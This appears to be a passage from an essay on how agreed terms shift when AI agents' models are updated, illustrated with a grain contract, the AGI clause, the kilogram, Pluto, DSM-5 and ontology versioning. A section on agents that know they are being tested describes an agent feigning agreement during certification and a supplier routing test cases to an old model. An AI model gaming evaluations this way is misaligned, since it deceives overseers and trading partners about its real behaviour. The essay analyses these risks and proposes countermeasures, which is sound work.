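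An honest supplier whose model changed by accident would face the same penalties. On average it would lose only what it had saved, but under the small random audit it would have a one in ten chance of paying more than ten times its savings. A cautious supplier might refuse to sign on those terms. The targeted audit is fairer to honest suppliers because its penalty is much closer to the savings.

### Evidence of good or bad faith

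A changed verdict doesn't prove bad faith. Suppose that one update in ten is opportunistic, that every opportunistic update reduces quarantines, and that half of honest updates do too. A reduction then raises the probability of opportunism only from 10% to 18%. The buyer needs other evidence, and five kinds are especially useful.

**The direction of the change.** If honest updates are equally likely to raise or lower the count, five reductions in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time. In Sunkavalli's study of essay graders, updates moved the average score in both directions, so a long run in one direction needs explaining. Within one update, 20 of the 25 changed verdicts favoured the supplier. If each verdict changed independently and was equally likely to go either way, a split at least that favourable to the supplier would happen about once in 490 times. But moving a single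 threshold can change many verdicts together, so the split is much weaker evidence than it looks. Even a long run of reductions across updates may come from the uneven checking described above.

An update that the supplier installed just after storage costs doubled is more suspicious than one it had to install because a provider withdrew the old model. When the supplier learned of the update's effect also matters. If its engineers measured the fall in quarantines in March and the supplier was still relying on the new verdicts in June, it can't claim it didn't know.

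**Notice.** A supplier that announces an update in advance and shares its results on the test batches gives the buyer a chance to object. Silence is ambiguous if the supplier never tested the update, but it is much stronger evidence of opportunism if the supplier tested it and withheld the results.

Adding examples of a new crop to the training data is an ordinary reason to retrain a model. Removing mouldy batches from the data, or relabelling them as clean without a laboratory result, is harder to justify. The buyer should also ask about models the supplier trained but did not install. A supplier that trained ten models and installed the one that quarantined the fewest batches may have biased the outcome without altering any data.

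**The most persuasive of the five tests is whether the supplier accepts the new reading when it costs money**, because a dishonest supplier can fake consistency only by giving up some of the savings. The updated model adds five batches to the original category, so the buyer can check whether the supplier quarantines them. If it releases the 20 batches under the new reading and the five under the old one, it is choosing whichever reading is cheaper. The buyer can also check how the supplier deals with farmers. If it pays them less for "contaminated" grain, the old, broader reading saves it money when it buys. A supplier that uses the old reading when it buys and the new one when it sells probably doesn't believe that either is what the word means.

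The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most sales of goods in the United States, requires merchants to be honest and to observe reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. A supplier with a sincere but self-serving reading could be honest and still fall short of those standards, for example by never testing an update that obviously affected quarantines. Even a supplier that is honest and deals fairly may have broken its duty if the old meaning governs.

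### When the agent knows it is being tested

The certification protocol, which compares two agents' verdicts on shared cases, assumes that agents answer honestly. Schoenegger and colleagues accept that an adversarial agent could pretend to agree during the test and then return to its own interpretation. They think this is probably beyond current systems, because the agent would have to recognise the test, foresee how its answers would affect its later access, keep up the pretence across many cases, and coordinate the switch back. But they did not test a strategic agent. They also list agents that behave differently under evaluation among the possible causes of diverging meanings.

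Their argument also leaves out the supplier, which owns the agent and could write a short program that sends test cases to the old model and ordinary batches to the new one. Neither model would need to plan anything, and the certificate would be accurate only for a model that the supplier no longer used for ordinary batches.

The buyer has limited means of preventing this. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that when several organisations run agents under agreed rules, none can control the whole system alone, and misaligned incentives cause new failures. Their analysis excludes cases where the people behind an agent break the agreed rules, such as a supplier deliberately swapping models for the test.

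Schoenegger and colleagues suggest testing at random times and holding some test cases back. Random timing helps little if the supplier's program can recognise a test case by its format. The buyer could instead have an independent inspector send prepared batches of grain through the supplier's ordinary intake, then check which ones the supplier quarantines. This tests what the supplier does with the grain as well as what its agent reports.

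### Who decides that "AGI" has arrived

Microsoft and OpenAI had to decide who would apply the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), on which billions of dollars depended. In 2019, OpenAI announced that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), their contract from that year, later an exhibit in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

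That definition leaves room for argument about which work counts and how much of it "most" means. According to OpenAI's website in November 2023, the board of its nonprofit parent would decide when OpenAI had attained AGI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reported that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover a system that the board had decided was AGI. The party that could gain from a declaration therefore had the power to make it. Anthony Casey, a law professor, told VentureBeat that he saw no legal obstacle to this arrangement, but that it could lead to a "big dispute".

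The companies reportedly also agreed on a financial test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites press reports of an undisclosed 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A dollar figure is more precise than "most economically valuable work", but the reported test depended on the profits the systems could generate, so the companies could still have disagreed about a forecast. The test also gave "AGI" a contractual meaning quite different from the one OpenAI used in public.

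Under the agreement Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel had to verify the declaration. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, so less depended on the term "AGI" than before.

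The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, which OpenAI had a financial reason to make. But Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use. An independent panel has no direct financial interest in the answer, but its independence doesn't give it a standard for deciding. In a February 2026 joint statement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

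Two months later, the companies stopped tying the revenue share to AGI. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same terms. OpenAI's *Our structure* page once gave the decision to the board, but the current version doesn't say who decides.

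Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) also reads the new wording as removing it. Both are clearly right about the revenue share. But the April announcement doesn't mention the expert panel or Microsoft's rights to research methods, so it leaves open whether a finding of AGI could still end those rights before 2030.

The grain parties could similarly agree on a fixed price for three years, however many batches the supplier labelled contaminated. But the supplier would still save $500 on every batch it released, and someone would still have to decide which grain was safe to mill into flour.

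## Redefining a shared term by agreed procedure

Microsoft and OpenAI made a disputed term matter less by changing its consequences. Parties can also keep the consequences and change the definition, if they do it openly and by a procedure that both accept. Metrologists, who study measurement, redefined the kilogram this way in 2019 with almost no disruption. Astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006 and still argue about the result. In 2013, psychiatrists merged Asperger's disorder into a broader diagnosis, after researchers had published very different estimates of how many people would no longer qualify for any autism diagnosis.

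### How the kilogram changed while weights stayed the same

From 1889, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, the international prototype, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps in a vault near Paris. When metrologists compared it with its official copies around 1990, most of the copies had become heavier relative to it, typically by about 50 micrograms over a century. Nobody could tell whether the copies had gained mass or the prototype had lost it, and by definition the prototype still had a mass of exactly 1 kg.

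A grain agreement would have the same defect if it defined "contaminated" as whatever the supplier's current model labels contaminated. The model's labels would be correct by definition, so the buyer couldn't call any change in them an error.

The new definition of the kilogram uses the Planck constant, h, a quantity in quantum physics whose unit is kg·m²/s. Other definitions already fix the metre and the second, so giving h an exact value of 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg·m²/s also fixes the kilogram.

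A device called a Kibble balance connects h to an actual weight. Its operators first pass a current I through a coil in a magnetic field, so that the force on the coil holds up a mass m against gravity, g. They then move the coil through the same field at speed v and measure the voltage U that this produces. Combining the two steps removes the strength of the field and the length of the wire:

m·g·v = U·I

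Quantum standards for voltage and resistance let the operators express the electrical power U·I as h multiplied by two measured frequencies and a known number. Before 2019, they put a known mass on the balance and solved for h. Now they use the fixed value of h to solve for the mass.

A second method counts the atoms in a nearly perfect sphere of silicon, which also gives a value for h. The two methods share few sources of error, so agreement between them was good evidence that neither had a large undetected error. In 2013, the international committee that advises on mass asked for at least three independent experiments, covering both methods, with relative uncertainties of no more than 5 parts in 10⁸. At least one had to reach 2 parts in 10⁸.

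By 2017, the best Kibble balance, in Canada, had reached an uncertainty of 0.9 parts in 10⁸, and the silicon method had reached 1.2. However, the Canadian balance and an American one differed by about 3 parts in 10⁸, nearly twice their combined uncertainty. In *The CODATA 2017 Values of h, e, k, and NA for the Revision of the SI*, Newell, Cabiati and colleagues (2018) calculated the final value, multiplying the experiments' uncertainties by 1.7 to allow for such differences. The combined value had an uncertainty of 1.0 part in 10⁸.

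The adopted text, BIPM's *Resolution 1 of the 26th CGPM* (2018), repeals the old definition. At the moment of the change, the prototype's mass was still 1 kg, but with an uncertainty of 1.0 part in 10⁸, or 10 micrograms, and from then on it had to be determined by experiment. Existing calibration certificates therefore stayed valid, and a kilo of fruit would still weigh a kilo (TRT World, *Kilo 2.0*).

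Electrical units did change slightly. Since 1990, laboratories had calibrated voltage and resistance with agreed values of two constants that differed slightly from the best later measurements. The 2018 resolution repealed those values too. Voltage readings rose by about 1 part in 10 million and resistance readings by about 2 parts in 100 million, so the measured value of a 10-volt standard rose by roughly a microvolt. Only the most precise laboratories had to make adjustments.

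The General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM) decided all this. Each member state has one vote there, as BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026) explains. The CGPM set the conditions for the change in 2011, confirmed them in 2014, voted in November 2018 and made the new definitions effective in May 2019. National laboratories paid for years of experiments, but the change cost ordinary users of weights almost nothing.

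Laboratories that share a good definition can still get different answers. Independent realisations of the new kilogram do not yet agree closely enough for each laboratory to rely on its own, so for now laboratories use a consensus value based on comparisons of those realisations. Two grain laboratories with the same written toxin limit might need a similar arrangement.

### Why the second stayed the same in 2026

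Since 1967, the second has been defined as the duration of 9,192,631,770 cycles of the radiation that matches a particular change in a caesium atom's energy. Optical clocks, which use other atoms and much higher frequencies, are now up to 100 times more accurate than caesium clocks. In 2022, the General Conference adopted BIPM's *Resolution 5*, which called for proposals by 2026 on which atom or group of atoms to use, with a new definition to follow in 2030.

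The conference met in Versailles from 13 to 15 October 2026 and did not redefine the second. Berliner Zeitung's *Die Sekunde bleibt* reports that in Resolution 4 the conference noted a lack of consensus and asked for a proposal by 2030 that includes a date for the change. Laboratories are working with 28 kinds of atom. Some metrologists want to base the new definition on one of them, and others on a combination, which has never been done for an SI unit. Parties to an agreement can get stuck in the same way when several translations of an old term fit equally well.

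Other obstacles were technical. BIPM's *Draft Resolutions of the General Conference on Weights and Measures* (January 2026) noted inconsistencies between some optical clocks and said that these clocks did not yet contribute enough to international atomic time. According to Berliner Zeitung, raising a clock by a centimetre changes its rate by about 1 part in 10¹⁸, as large as the uncertainty of the best optical clocks. Metrologists could ignore this effect under the old definition, but they have to agree on a reference height before they can use the new precision worldwide.

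The postponement is reasonable because the caesium second still works. The conference's written criteria were not all met, so the old definition stayed in force by default. Parties to an agreement could adopt the same default, so that they still have a working term if an attempt to redefine it fails.

Waiting can also have drawbacks, as the same conference's decision on leap seconds illustrates. Timekeepers occasionally add a second to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time, to keep it close to the Earth's rotation. The conference had planned to end this practice by 2035. Infobae's *Quiénes son los miembros de la Conferencia General de Pesas y Medidas* (2026) reports that the conference has now moved the date to 20 May 2027, with only Russia voting against, and raised the permitted gap between UTC and the Earth's rotation from 0.9 seconds to an hour.

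The January draft estimated a 30% chance that timekeepers would otherwise have to remove a second by 2035, which they have never done. It estimated that preparing for this would cost industries about as much as preparing for the millennium bug. It also warned that a delay might lead some organisations to switch to the time broadcast by navigation satellites. Anyone who planned around 2035 has lost almost eight years of notice, but keeping that date might have cost users more and divided them between two time standards.

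### Pluto and the definition of "planet"

In 2005, astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, a body beyond Neptune that seemed larger than Pluto. Either Eris was a planet too or astronomers needed a reason to treat the two differently. The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which approves names for celestial bodies, settled the matter in its Resolution B5 (2006). In the solar system, a planet must now meet three criteria:

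1. It orbits the Sun.
2. It has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round.
3. It has "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit".

Pluto meets the first two criteria but shares its region with many other icy bodies, so it became a "dwarf planet", which under the resolution is not a kind of planet. The other eight planets kept their status.

The procedure was much hastier than the one for the kilogram. The first public draft, published on 16 August 2006, would have produced 12 planets. Eight days later, members voted on a very different text, and only those in the hall in Prague could vote. They passed the definition by a majority so large that nobody counted the votes. A separate resolution on Pluto's new category passed by 237 votes to 157. Fewer than 5% of the union's roughly 9,000 members took part in the counted vote.

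One objection is that the third criterion is vague. Alan Stern, who led NASA's mission to Pluto, pointed out that asteroids also cross or share the orbits of Earth and Jupiter. *What Is a Planet?* (Soter, 2006) answered by comparing each body's mass with the total mass of everything else in its orbital zone. The ratio is about 1.7 million for Earth and 5,100 for Mars, the lowest of the eight planets, but only 0.33 for the asteroid Ceres and 0.07 for Pluto. No known body in the solar system falls near the middle of that gap, so the vague wording causes little practical trouble. A vague toxin limit would cause much more trouble, because many batches have readings near the boundary.

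Objections to the choice of criteria are harder to answer. *Moons Are Planets* (Metzger, Grundy and colleagues, 2022) argues that planetary scientists find it more useful to classify bodies by their geology than by their orbits, which would make Pluto and large moons planets. The IAU definition also excludes the thousands of planets around other stars, for which the IAU has a separate working definition. *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets* (Margot, Gladman and Yang, 2024) proposes numerical limits that would cover planets around both the Sun and other stars. Pluto would still not qualify, because it has about a seventh of the proposed minimum mass.

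Publishers and museums had to revise their books and displays, but hardly any payment or legal duty depended on whether Pluto was a planet. Scientists who preferred another definition could keep using it in their work. In a contract, one party might lose money under the new definition and the other under the old one, so a disputed vote would be far more damaging.

### How Asperger's disorder became part of a wider diagnosis

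The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which clinicians use to make diagnoses. Schools, insurers and public agencies often rely on those diagnoses to decide who gets support. The fourth edition, DSM-IV, listed Asperger's disorder, autistic disorder and PDD-NOS as separate diagnoses. PDD-NOS was for people with similar difficulties who did not fit the other categories.

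Clinicians applied these labels inconsistently. *A Multisite Study of the Clinical Diagnosis of Different Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Lord, Petkova and colleagues, 2012) examined 2,102 people assessed at 12 university sites. Scores on standard tests were similar across sites, but specific diagnoses differed because clinicians weighted the same information differently and used different cut-offs. Two grain models can give different labels for the same reasons.

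The fifth edition, DSM-5 (2013), replaced the separate labels with one diagnosis, autism spectrum disorder. The association also changed the criteria, which could exclude people even though the merger alone need not have. For Asperger's disorder, DSM-IV required two of four social signs and one of four kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour. DSM-5 requires all three of its social criteria and at least two of four kinds of such behaviour.

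Researchers estimated how many people with an existing diagnosis would meet the new criteria. McPartland, Reichow and Volkmar (2012) used checklists from a field trial for the previous edition in *Sensitivity and Specificity of Proposed DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for Autism Spectrum Disorder*. Huerta, Bishop and colleagues (2012) used more detailed research assessments in *Application of DSM-5 Criteria for Autism Spectrum Disorder to Three Samples of Children*. Maenner, Rice and colleagues (2014) reviewed school and medical records for *Potential Impact of DSM-5 Criteria on Autism Spectrum Disorder Prevalence Estimates*.

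| Study | People with an earlier diagnosis or classification | Evidence | Share meeting the new criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| McPartland and colleagues | 657 people from the early 1990s | Clinicians' checklists | 61% |
| Maenner and colleagues | 6,577 eight-year-olds in a US monitoring programme | School and medical records | 81% |
| Huerta and colleagues | 4,453 children | Research assessments, mainly parents' reports | 91% |

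The estimates for Asperger's disorder were even further apart. McPartland and colleagues found that only 25% of people with that diagnosis would meet the new criteria. Kim, Fombonne and colleagues (2014) reassessed children from a population survey in South Korea and put the share at 92%.

The lowest figures probably overstate the loss. The old checklists did not cover everything in DSM-5, such as unusual reactions to sounds or textures, so a person could fail a new criterion because nobody had recorded the relevant fact.

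The highest general estimate also needs caution, because more people still meet the criteria when they are read loosely. In the study by Huerta and colleagues, 47% of children with other diagnoses also met the criteria on parents' reports alone. In the study by McPartland and colleagues, only 5% of people without an autism diagnosis did. The results therefore partly reflect differences in how researchers applied the same text.

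DSM-5 includes a note to protect people with existing diagnoses from this uncertainty. Anyone with a well-established DSM-IV diagnosis of autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder or PDD-NOS should receive the diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder. This is grandfathering, which lets cases settled under an old definition keep their status under a new one. It makes diagnosis less consistent, because two people with identical symptoms may be treated differently if one saw a clinician in 2012 and the other in 2014. People without a diagnosis were therefore the most exposed to the change. The manual also could not bind insurers or schools, and the note did not preserve the name "Asperger's", which some people valued as part of their identity.

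Later totals do not measure how many people missed out on a diagnosis. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that 1 in 68 eight-year-olds had autism in 2012 and 1 in 31 in 2022. Awareness and screening changed over the same period, so the total could have risen even if some people lost access to a diagnosis.

The association gave more notice than the astronomers had. It published draft criteria in 2010 and held three rounds of public comment before its trustees approved the manual in December 2012. Even so, the text was ambiguous about whether a person had to meet all three social criteria until the association added the word "all" in a 2022 revision. The association now accepts proposals for changes at any time instead of saving them for a new edition. In January 2026, one of its committees set out plans for a successor to DSM-5, including a possible new name, the *Diagnostic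 and Scientific Manual*. More frequent changes could correct mistakes sooner, but they would make it more important for clinicians to note in each record which criteria they used.

### What two agents could copy

**Numerical continuity** is the most useful feature to copy, and the grain parties can test for it. Suppose they want to replace their models' verdicts with a toxin limit and have stored samples of the 1,000 batches from signing. Laboratory readings show that a limit of 8 units would cover 57 of the original 60 contaminated batches and add 4 others. The total would barely change, from 60 to 61, but losing 3 of the 60 gives a Wilson upper bound of about 12% on the true loss rate, well above the 5% tolerance in the earlier certification example. A limit of 7 units would cover all 60 and add 15. With no losses, the Wilson bound is 4.3% and the stricter exact bound is 4.9%, so this limit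 passes by either measure.

The lower limit preserves the buyer's protection but costs the supplier $7,500 per 1,000 batches, at the earlier figure of $500 per quarantine. The buyer could pay a higher price in return. Redefining the kilogram required no such bargain because metrologists could choose the new number so that nobody's weights changed. With grain, there may be no limit that matches the old category exactly, so the parties have to decide who pays for the difference. Like the metrologists, they should also have two laboratories check the readings by different methods before relying on them.

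Agents can easily copy the practice of giving advance notice. They can set a date for the change, run both definitions on new batches until then, and keep the old definition if the new one fails its tests. The people who own the mill or store the grain may need months to adapt, even though software can switch definitions in seconds.

A **recognised authority** is harder to copy. The General Conference can redefine a unit because a treaty among its member states gave it that power, whereas the supplier's and buyer's agents have only the authority their firms delegate. An updated agent should not be able to approve a definition just because it matches how its new model uses the term. The firms could require approval from a person on each side, or name an independent laboratory to decide when they disagree. The laboratory would still need written criteria, since the vote on "planet" ended the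 IAU's procedure without persuading many people who used the word.

**Grandfathering** suits decisions that are already complete. If the parties adopt the 7-unit limit in June, a 7.5-unit batch that the buyer accepted and paid for in May should not become a breach of contract, and the payment should stand. But the parties don't have to keep the old judgment that the grain was safe to eat. If new evidence shows that 7.5 units is dangerous, the buyer may still need to keep that batch out of flour.

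## Versioning a shared vocabulary

Once the grain parties adopt the 7-unit limit in June, "contaminated" will have two senses in their records, and later readers will have to know which one applies. Biologists, librarians and hospitals have this problem on a far larger scale, because huge numbers of records cite terms whose definitions keep changing. They have developed rules for changing a formal vocabulary without making old records unreadable.

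### Which records survive a change

*Ontology versioning on the Semantic Web* (Klein and Fensel, 2001) distinguishes between reading old records with a new version of the vocabulary and reading new records with an old version. A revision can be safe in both cases, only one, or neither.

| Kind of revision | Old records read with the new version | New records read with the old version | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
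| Fully compatible | Valid | Valid | Correcting the wording of a description |
| Backward compatible | Valid | Not always | Adding an independent class |
| Upward compatible | Not always | Valid | Removing an independent class |
| Incompatible | Not always | Not always | Moving a class in the hierarchy |

Their main example is a vocabulary for Dutch education. The first version defines a university as an institute that provides academic education. The second adds a separate class, HBO, for institutes that provide professional education. This is backward compatible because no existing definition changes. In 2000 the Dutch government allowed both kinds of institute to call themselves universities, so the third version defines a university as providing academic or professional education. A program that reads an old web page with this version draws no false conclusion, because every university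 in the old sense is also one in the new sense. However, it can no longer infer that the university provides academic education.

In an agreement, a wider definition can do more damage. If a foundation had promised in 1995 to pay a grant to every Dutch "university", it would have to pay the HBO institutes too if the promise were read using the third version. Klein and Fensel warn about the opposite change, in which a definition narrows and old records no longer fit it. The invented grain update had both effects, dropping 20 batches and adding 5.

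How the editors publish a change also matters. In the HBO example, a reader who doesn't know about the new version still interprets every old page correctly, but one who knows about it and can't see the old version can't be sure that any term still means the same. This is a reason to keep every old version available, preferably with a statement of how its concepts relate to the new ones. Publishing changes silently is not a reliable alternative, because it works only when the editors happen to leave existing definitions alone.

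Klein and Fensel propose two-part version numbers, like those of software libraries. A backward-compatible addition raises the second number, and an incompatible change raises the first. Each record cites the lowest version that contains everything it uses. Suppose version 1.0 has concepts A, B and C, version 1.1 adds D, and version 1.2 adds E. A record that uses A, C and D cites 1.1, even if 1.2 is out, and a program with any version from 1.1 until 2.0 can read it. For the grain parties, adding a separate term for broken kernels would make version 1.1, while replacing their models' verdicts with a 7-unit limit would require version 2.0.

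Someone has to decide whether a change is big enough to need a new version number. The Dublin Core group, which maintains standard terms for describing documents, once gave its terms new identifiers when it made the definitions more precise. Librarians then had to handle several identifiers for equivalent concepts, and the group went back to one. Klein and Fensel leave such decisions to the author of the revision when the logical definitions stay the same. That is unsuitable for two parties with opposed interests, particularly if the supplier is the author. Their classification also treats a reworded description as fully compatible. But a language model may use the description as its only definition, so even a small rewording could change its verdicts. The parties should run the anchor set after every edit.

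The Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard language for writing ontologies, has fields for much of this. An ontology can include a version identifier, a link to the prior version, and a statement that it is backward compatible or incompatible with an earlier one. Enterprise Knowledge's *Top 5 Tips for Managing and Versioning an Ontology* recommends storing the version information inside the ontology so the two stay together. But the compatibility statements are annotations that record what the editors believe, and software that reasons over the ontology doesn't check them.

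### Comparing versions by structure

Programmers find changes in code by comparing text files. Noy and Musen (2002), in *PROMPTDIFF*, point out that this doesn't work for ontologies, because two identical ontologies can have different text. Their program uses ten matchers, each with its own rule of thumb for deciding which concepts in two versions correspond. Each matcher's results become input for the others, and the program keeps running them until they produce nothing new.

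In an example, Noy (2004) compares two small wine vocabularies. The first divides wine into white, blush and red, and the second into white, rosé and red. Once a program has matched white with white and red with red, only "blush" and "rosé" are left, so it can infer that one replaced the other.

The program correctly identified 96% of matches between versions from large projects. That figure may overstate how well it would handle agreed terms that change, because most of an ontology usually stays the same from one version to the next. If 90 of 100 concepts were unchanged and the program matched all of them, a 96% success rate would mean it missed 4 of the 10 that had changed. The inference about rosé can also go wrong. If a new grain vocabulary dropped "contaminated" and added "spoiled" in the same place, a program might report a change of name, even though "spoiled" covered only mouldy grain.

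### Measuring how far a concept has moved

In *Concept drift and how to identify it*, Wang, Schlobach and Klein (2011) use "concept drift" for changes in a written vocabulary, not in the statistical sense used so far. They divide a concept's meaning into three parts that can change separately: its label, its intension and its extension. The European Union has changed in all three. Its label used to be "European Community", its definition grew from an economic community to a political union, and its membership grew from 6 countries to 27 by 2007.

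A convenient way to measure a change in extension is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of members two sets share by the number that belong to at least one of them:

J = |old ∩ new| / |old ∪ new|

For the EU, the index is 15/25, or 0.60, between 1995 and 2004, and 25/27, or 0.93, between 2006 and 2007. For the invented grain update it is 40/65, or 0.62, although the label hasn't changed. The same index works for an intension if the definition is a list of properties. Suppose the old definition of "contaminated" is "contains mould toxin" and "unsafe as flour", and the new one is "contains mould toxin" and "unsafe in its intended use". The two definitions share one of three distinct properties, so the index is 0.33.

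These comparisons assume that someone already knows which old concept corresponds to which new one. Wang and colleagues offer two approaches. In the first, a concept persists through its changes, and the analyst checks whether part of its old meaning has shifted closer to another concept. For example, the six founding members of the EU now resemble "Central European states" more than they resemble "EU countries". In the second, a concept exists only at one moment, and the analyst links it to the most similar concept in the next version. A concept splits when its label, intension and extension lead to different successors.

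The term "contaminated" splits in this way in the earlier example, where mouldy grain becomes "spoiled" and only grain with chemical residues stays "contaminated". If 40 of the original 60 batches were mouldy and 20 had residues, matching the old term by label gives the new "contaminated", which covers only a third of those batches. Matching it by extension gives "spoiled", which covers two-thirds.

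Wang and colleagues tried their methods on four kinds of vocabulary, and in three cases experts confirmed that some of the results were useful. They don't claim this as a formal evaluation. Fokkens, ter Braake and colleagues also object, in *On the Semantics of Concept Drift*, that only a change of intension should count as concept drift. The extension of "pig" changes whenever a pig is born or slaughtered, but nobody would say the concept had changed. The objection is right about pigs and about a new harvest, but it is weaker when the old and new versions sort the same 1,000 batches.

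### Identifiers that outlive their terms

Biological vocabularies separate a term's name from its identifier, which is usually a meaningless number. Editors can then improve the name without breaking the records that use the number. This fails if someone gives an old number a new meaning, as the United Nations did when it moved a different trade into class 4763.

Cell Ontology, a vocabulary of cell types, never loses an identifier, according to its *Keep terms up-to-date*. When editors retire a term, they mark it as deprecated, remove its logical links to other terms and add one of two tags. "Term replaced by" gives a single successor, to which a program can safely move old records. "Consider" lists possible successors, from which a person has to choose. For example, the obsolete term for osteoprogenitor cells has one replacement, while the obsolete term "cell by function" has three candidates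 ("cell", "native cell" and "cell in vitro"), because every cell has some function, which made the old term no more specific than "cell".

The Gene Ontology, which biologists use to record what genes do, has the same two tags, according to its *Obsoleting an Existing Ontology Term*. Documentation from INCATools, a software project for such vocabularies, shows the record of a retired term, "ribosomal chaperone activity". The editors retired it because it referred to a class of gene products and a biological process instead of a molecular function. The old definition is still in the record, so a scientist who finds the identifier in an old paper can look up what it meant.

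Editors also have duties to users. OBO Foundry's *Principle* on the stability of term meaning, which covers many biological ontologies, tells them to announce a term's retirement in advance and advise users on replacements. It also allows for retiring a term when its definition is so vague, restrictive or widely misunderstood that it isn't worth repairing. Gene Ontology's *Merging Ontology Terms* tells editors to check how existing records use two terms before merging them, since a term's actual use may not match its definition. The same check would be valuable for "contaminated".

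SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary for patient records, includes the reason a concept became inactive. A duplicate gets a "same as" link to the concept that remains. An ambiguous concept gets "possibly equivalent to" links to each of its possible meanings. A hospital can then automatically update records that use a duplicate and send those that use an ambiguous concept to a clinician.

Gene Ontology's *Best Practices* tells users always to work with up-to-date data. That suits a researcher, who wants the best current account of a gene. The rule would be a mistake in a contract, because the grain buyer paid for protection under a particular definition.

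### A diagnosis that became two

Mondo, a vocabulary of diseases, draws on OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders. OMIM once had an entry for permanent neonatal diabetes, which begins in early infancy and doesn't go away. It later renamed this entry "permanent neonatal 1" and created a general series with the old name, because similar diseases can have different genetic causes. Mondo's *sop splitting terms* uses this as its example of a split. To split a term, editors notify users, wait two release cycles for objections, create new terms with new identifiers, and make the old term obsolete.

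An old record with the original diagnosis could now mean either the subtype or the general disease. Suppose a hospital has 100 such records. A genetic test shows the cause of subtype 1 in 30 of them and another cause in 25, and the other 45 have no test. A program that moved every record to subtype 1 would mislabel 25 patients and might mislabel some of the 45 without a test. Moving every record to the general term would avoid errors but lose the known cause for 55 patients. The best the program can do is use the test results where they exist and leave the other 45 under the general term, because those records lack the information that any mapping would need to assign a subtype.

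A duty can be easier to carry over to a new vocabulary than a record. If an insurer had promised to pay for "permanent neonatal diabetes", the general term would still cover all 100 patients, and no one would need to work out their subtypes. If a new grain vocabulary split "contaminated" into chemical and mouldy grain, the parties could require quarantine for both. They would need to classify the old batches only if the two kinds now had different consequences, such as different penalties.

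### Agents that can use different versions

In *The Semantic Training Gap*, Chethan (2026), an engineer at Siemens, describes similar problems among AI agents that analyse factory data. On one platform, nothing ensured that agents working together used the same version of the definitions, so one could use version 1 of the list of machine stations while another used version 2. Chethan doesn't report how often this happened or whether it caused wrong decisions. The agents could also call the same station "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area", and only the first matched the official list.

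In the preprint's experiment, a language model answered 72 questions about six simulated industries by calling database tools. When it could enter any text as an identifier, it made one up for 31 of them (43%). In 27 of those cases the database returned nothing, which the model took to mean that there was no data or no problem. When the tools accepted only identifiers from the current vocabulary, it invented none. Chethan acknowledges that a plain list of permitted values would probably have prevented most of these errors. The experiment didn't test different versions, and it used a different platform from the one where Chethan had noticed the problem.

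Chethan's proposed rules are still sensible. Editors store each version as a dated snapshot that nobody can alter, all agents in a session use the same one, and every result carries the version that produced it. An identifier alone isn't enough, because S4 is a bonding station in the aerospace vocabulary and a tablet press in the pharmaceutical one. These rules cover only a single conversation. A grain agreement may last for years, so the parties would have to specify the version in the agreement itself.

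### What agent protocols negotiate

The Model Context Protocol is a standard way for AI models to find and call outside tools. Under its 2025 specifications, the program using the tool opens the connection by proposing a protocol version, identified by a date. The server either accepts it or replies with another version it supports, and if the two have none in common, the connection ends. The agreed version determines the format of the messages. Each tool also has a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs. A schema can require the value of "contaminated" to be true or false, but it doesn't ensure that two models will classify the same batches as contaminated.

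Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, works similarly in its 2025 versions. Each agent publishes a card that lists its skills and the protocol version it supports. The card also gives the agent's own version number, but the provider chooses the numbering, so an unchanged number doesn't prove that the model is unchanged. The protocol allows extensions with their own identifiers, and the grain parties could use one to name their vocabulary and its version. An older standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents already had an optional "ontology" field in every message. With either method, the agents would only have agreed on which document to consult.

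### The same definition, read by another model

Klein and Fensel noticed in 2001 that a program usually has an internal model besides the ontology, and that the two can become incompatible. They left this problem for later work. This is the main problem for an AI agent, because its internal model determines what the written definition covers.

Suppose version 2.0 of the grain vocabulary defines "contaminated" as "containing enough mould toxin to be dangerous in its intended use", and both parties' agents cite that version in every message. The supplier then retrains its model, which stops applying the term to 20 of the original 60 batches. The term's identifier, definition and version number stay the same, so a structural comparison shows no difference. Citing the model's version too would help, but hosted models can change without being renamed. The parties would have to rerun the stored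 cases to find the 20 batches.

A numerical definition makes this less likely. But if the supplier's model estimates the toxin from colour and moisture because laboratory tests are expensive, two versions can still give different answers on whether a batch is above 7 units.

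## Drafting an agreement that survives a model update

A new model can apply an unchanged definition differently, so the grain agreement has to specify what happens then. Finance has two tested precedents. Loan contracts use accounting terms whose standards change every year, and trillions of dollars' worth of contracts relied on LIBOR, an interest rate that regulators shut down.

### Accounting terms in loan contracts

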